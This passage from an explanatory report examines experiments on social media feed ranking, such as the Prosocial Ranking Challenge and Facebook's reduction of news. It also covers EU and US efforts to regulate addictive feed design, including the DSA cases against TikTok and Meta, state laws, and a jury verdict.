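*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political opponents or inform people better, and chose three with help from expert judges. They added two of their own, built with classifiers from Google's Jigsaw unit, which also helped fund the study.

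The analysis covers the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week and completed at least one survey, out of 17,095 who installed it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group that kept the platform's own order. The posts in everyone's feed went through the same server and came back after half a second, so loading time couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Nobody's feed changed for at least the first two weeks, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person.

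| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Lower, not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took an unexpected side | Lower, not significant |
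| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Lower, not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets on topics that suited the user, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The measure combined people's warmth towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends in it. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. In the United States, that gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of growth in reverse. Some of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmth towards their own party, which not everyone would consider progress.

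Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Add News was the one ranking designed to inform people rather than to reduce polarisation. With that ranking, polarisation fell, but knowledge of the news didn't measurably improve.

The polarisation result is fragile by itself. It is significant at the 5% level, but the researchers tested ten main outcomes, and only 3,739 people answered the final survey. By the formula n = 15.7/d², a simple comparison would need about 21,500 answers per group to detect an effect of 0.027 reliably. Surveying the same people before and after reduces that number, but effects found near the limit of what a study can detect still tend to be overestimates. It is more reassuring that the estimates for all five rankings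 point the same way, and that in an earlier Facebook experiment by Ro'ee Levy, people who subscribed to news outlets from the other side became less polarised by a similar amount (0.96 points).

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 points with the 2.1 points in the *Science* study. The comparison is loose, because that study measured feelings towards the other party rather than the gap between feelings towards the two parties. It also targeted hostile political posts directly and lasted only ten days.

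The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's results are compatible with the null results from Meta's 2020 election experiments. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, and the largest effect in the challenge was slightly more than a third of that.

### Whether a better feed has to cost engagement

The rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X.

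If a platform's ranking already maximised the time people spent there, any change to it would reduce that time. Facebook's result is consistent with this. On X, however, outsiders increased time spent and reduced polarisation in the same experiment, which suggests that X could have done both. The exception was Diverse Approval, which reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms.

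Users' reports of their experiences on social media over the previous two weeks worsened by 0.038 standard deviations. Two rankings accounted for most of this decline, Add News (−0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). Both showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow, which may have displaced posts they valued, and news is often unpleasant to read. The ranking called "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarisation without a significant decline in reported experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

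The study therefore weakens the claim that any socially better ranking must reduce a company's traffic. It doesn't show that a platform can rank by long-term user value without losing traffic, because none of the five rankings aimed to increase that value. The experience questions come closest to measuring it, and the answers got slightly worse.

The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on phones. Participants had to spend at least 30% of their social media time on a desktop, so someone at that minimum still saw the platform's own ranking for the other 70%. This probably made the effects on attitudes smaller. The desktop restriction also makes the extra time on X harder to interpret, since some people may have switched from their phones.

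The participants weren't typical users either. Market research firms recruited them, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and all of them were willing to let researchers record their feeds. People who left the study didn't differ significantly between the groups, so the comparison is fair, but the results may not apply to people who would never install such an extension.

Stray and colleagues expect a full launch to reduce polarisation more, because friends would influence each other and creators would have a reason to post more constructively. Like other experiments on individuals, one with a few thousand people can't test this. Facebook's 2018 change showed that creators can also respond in unwelcome ways. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward "nuance" too, but dropped that classifier because it mostly detected long comments. If a platform had launched it, publishers would probably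 have learned to write longer comments.

A ranking designed to change political feelings also raises an ethical question, even if the change is small. Stray and colleagues reply that they want to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it or enforce agreement. But the study's participants had consented, while users of a platform that adopted such a ranking might not know about it.

### What public data can show

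Outsiders can also learn about ranking from public reactions to posts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* used 7.9 billion reactions to 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025. It compared them with 1.9 billion reactions to posts by 21 other pages, such as Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League.

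Reactions to news fell by 78% between 2021 and 2024, after Facebook began reducing political content, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. News organisations hadn't cut back on posting, and the researchers found no general drop in news consumption, no loss of Facebook users and no similar decline on other platforms. Reactions began to recover around the 2024 election and after Meta ended the policy in January 2025, especially for low-quality outlets. The decline started and stopped with announced policies and affected only the content they targeted, which is strong evidence that ranking caused much of it.

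The size of the effect is less certain because the comparison pages may have benefited from the change. When news disappears from a feed, other posts take its place. Suppose both kinds of page start at 100 reactions, then news falls to 22 and the others rise to 178. News is then down 88% relative to the other pages, but part of that gap may be attention that moved from news to those pages.

The study also uses reactions as a proxy for views, because the researchers couldn't observe views for every post. It identified 399 Facebook and Meta policy announcements over the period, so it can't show which change in the ranking mattered most. It also can't show whether people were better informed or happier with less news. Public data can help detect what a platform promotes but are much less useful for measuring how that affects people.

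Platforms can also withdraw the data. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers and journalists had used to follow public posts.

### The "Better Feeds" recommendations

The *Better Feeds* guide from the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that lawmakers require platforms to produce the missing evidence. Its recommendations cover disclosure, default settings and long-running experiments.

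Platforms would publish the data and weights their recommender systems use, along with the metrics they use to measure long-term user value and to judge their product teams. Disclosing the team metrics would answer the question Senator Coons put to Facebook. Users would get a choice of recommender systems, including at least one designed for long-term value, which minors would get by default because few people change their settings.

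Platforms would also have to run holdout experiments lasting at least 12 months, publish aggregate results on harms and let an independent auditor check them. A year is long enough to reveal reversals like the one in Facebook's notification test, but a holdout wouldn't measure how creators adapt.

Such a holdout also has to be large. If a platform with 45 million monthly users puts 1% of them in the holdout, and 2% of those 450,000 people answer a survey, it gets 9,000 responses. Comparing these with 9,000 responses from other users, the platform could reliably detect an effect no smaller than about 0.042 standard deviations. Serious harm to a small minority could lower the average by much less than that, so the platform could accurately report that it found no effect and still miss the harm. A useful rule would have to specify how long the test runs, how precise the measurement must be,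 and which vulnerable groups to sample separately.

### What the EU's Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, as *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) explains. Article 34 requires these services to assess the "systemic risks" they pose, including risks to minors and to physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

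Platforms send their assessments to the regulators, and independent auditors check compliance every year. Platforms may remove confidential information from the public version. They must also offer users a feed that isn't based on profiling them, though it needn't be the default.

Under Article 40, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, mention A/B test results as an example of what they can request. This access could eventually be more valuable than the risk reports, because it would let outsiders see experiments that companies chose not to publish. But researchers can't order new experiments, so they are limited to what platforms have already measured.

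Some risk reports address the problem more directly than others. Isola found that Meta's reports for Facebook and Instagram don't list mental well-being as a separate risk. Meta's stated reason is that well-being is relevant to all the risks. TikTok's 2023 report didn't mention excessive use. After the Commission opened an investigation in 2024, TikTok added a category for online well-being and listed measures such as a default 60-minute daily limit for minors.

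In its 2025 risk assessment report, TikTok rates risks without measuring them. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how the company deals with "Concentrated Content", repeated videos on one theme that break no rules but may harm people who see many of them. In the report, TikTok rates all "Online Engagement Risks" together, as medium-high before safeguards and medium after.

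TikTok cites its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges to support the lower rating. But its main safeguard against repetition, a model that spaces out similar videos, works on videos that break no rules, so the removal figures would be the same whether a teenager saw two sad videos in a row or twenty. Isola adds that TikTok doesn't state in the report how much repetition it tolerates, and that it measures tools for users by how many people adopt them rather than by their effects.

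TikTok could show whether the safeguard works by counting videos on the same theme in the feeds of a random sample of users, with and without the safeguard, much as it did for the boy in New York.

### The Commission's cases in 2026

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), the Commission said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The company's logs already contain these signs, so measuring them doesn't require a survey.

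*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

On 10 July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, build in real breaks and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). Autoplay is either on or off, but nobody has defined how much less engagement-oriented the ranking must be. Meta could lower the weight on comments, raise the weight on survey answers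 or do both, and regulators would need before-and-after measurements to judge whether it had complied.

On 6 November, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* objected to "rabbit holes" in the ranking, where a user who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. The preliminary finding covers both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its safeguards. The harm it describes comes from a sequence of videos, so a platform can't answer it by showing that each video was acceptable.

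All these findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them before the Commission makes a final decision. As of December 2026, the cases had not yet established what makes a feed lawful.

The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) describe in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* as the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The Commission published the Digital Fairness Act proposal on 11 November. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would let the Commission impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some infringements, but the European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on it.

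Shortly before the proposal appeared, Isola expected it to give people controls to switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Few people use existing controls, so that would probably change much less than the defaults the Commission wants from Meta. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok's effects on teenagers to argue for binding design rules instead of piecemeal fixes.

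The European Policy Centre, a think tank, reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* that Apple, Google, TikTok and others, by contrast, told the Commission that existing law already covers these harms. The think tank acknowledges that the DSA already bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. But Verfassungsblog calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. If that is right, existing law covers addictive design less clearly than the companies suggest.

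### State laws and jury verdicts in the United States

California and New York passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. The term covers most feeds that choose or order posts using information about the user, but a chronological feed of followed accounts remains legal.

These laws replace one kind of ranking with another but don't require anyone to check whether children benefit. The main experiments on chronological feeds studied adults, who spent less time on Facebook and Instagram but saw more content from untrustworthy sources. A feed ranked by a teenager's own survey answers would probably also count as addictive under these laws, because it uses information about her. *Better Feeds* would make a feed designed for long-term value the default for minors, while California and New York would require a parent's permission for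 it.

Minnesota's 2024 law requires platforms to disclose how they assess users' views of content quality and how they weigh those views against other signals. Platforms must also describe product experiments on 1,000 or more users, including how the experiments affected people's exposure to content they consider low-quality or unwanted. This is closer to what an outsider needs, although the experiment results would still have all the faults of short tests.

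| Law or proposal | What it asks for | Who measures | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Better Feeds* (proposal) | Weights, team metrics and harms in holdouts of at least 12 months | The platform, checked by an auditor | The public, in aggregate |
| Digital Services Act | Systemic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards | The platform, checked by an auditor | Regulators in full, the public in part, and approved researchers on request |
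| California | Number of minors, and how many have a parent's consent for an addictive feed | The platform | The public, once a year |
| New York | Users' ages and parental consent, but no effects on users | The platform | The attorney general, when enforcing the law |
| Minnesota | How ranking uses judgements of quality, and results of product experiments | The platform | The public |

Courts have also put pressure on companies. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, responsible for damaging the mental health of a young woman who says she became addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed in July, disputing the jury's conclusion that it had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being (Associated Press'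 *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)). YouTube appealed days later (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

The verdict concerns one person's experience of whole products, so engineers can't learn from it which part of a ranking formula caused the harm. It also doesn't require either company to measure anything. The states' larger case against Meta settled without a verdict. Most of what the public has learned from trials comes from the internal documents they brought out.

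### Objections to testing and disclosure

Privacy is a serious concern because a feed contains other people's posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge collected 196 million items that its participants saw, and most of the people who wrote them had not joined the study. Detailed logs of what someone watches at night can also reveal an illness or a sexual orientation, even without a name. To address this, the DSA requires researchers to show that they can keep the data secure. Privacy is a strong reason to withhold individual records but a weak reason to withhold the average results of an experiment such as a holdout, which carry far less risk.

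Companies are also right to worry that some spammers will exploit published weights, but secrecy hasn't prevented this kind of exploitation. Political parties in Poland and Spain worked out what Facebook's ranking rewarded and changed their posts to match, although Facebook hadn't published its weights. Weights on comments or shares are easy to exploit because anyone can provoke a comment. A platform could publish those weights and keep the details of its spam detection private. Companies may also game the measurements, for example by trying several survey questions and reporting only the one with the most flattering results, so a regulator would need to set the question in advance.

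Free speech protections are a bigger obstacle to regulating platforms in the United States than in Europe. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform exercises its own speech rights when it applies its content standards to a feed. The Court did not decide whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A platform that ranks purely by engagement may therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that tries to judge quality. In 2025, a federal appeals court allowed most of California's law on addictive feeds to stand while the case continued. A 2024 ruling blocked parts of another California law, which made platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Requiring platforms to disclose a numerical weight is less likely to raise free speech problems than requiring them to explain what counts as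 harmful.

In Europe, the corresponding argument is that regulation infringes the freedom to conduct a business. X made this argument against a 2025 decision about its paid verification badges, and the Commission replied that the law may limit this freedom if the limits are necessary and proportionate. Isola expects the same test to apply to addictive design, where the features that create the risk also bring in advertising revenue.

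Long holdouts are a burden, but a manageable one for the largest companies, which already run them. A rule requiring them would need an exception for safeguards. Otherwise it could force other platforms to withhold safeguards from some users, as TikTok did. Smaller companies would struggle to collect enough survey answers, which is a reason to limit the duty to very large platforms, as the DSA does.

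The hardest objection to disclosure is that it may discourage companies from studying harm at all, as the risk of lawsuits may already do. General duties to assess risk don't remove the incentive to avoid such research, because the company still decides what to examine.

Requiring a particular measurement would work better. If a law specifies the holdout, the survey question, the number of answers and the publication date, a company can't avoid an unwelcome result by not looking for it. Research beyond the required minimum would still carry legal risk. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by limiting how plaintiffs may use voluntary studies, but this would also protect a company that found serious harm and did nothing.
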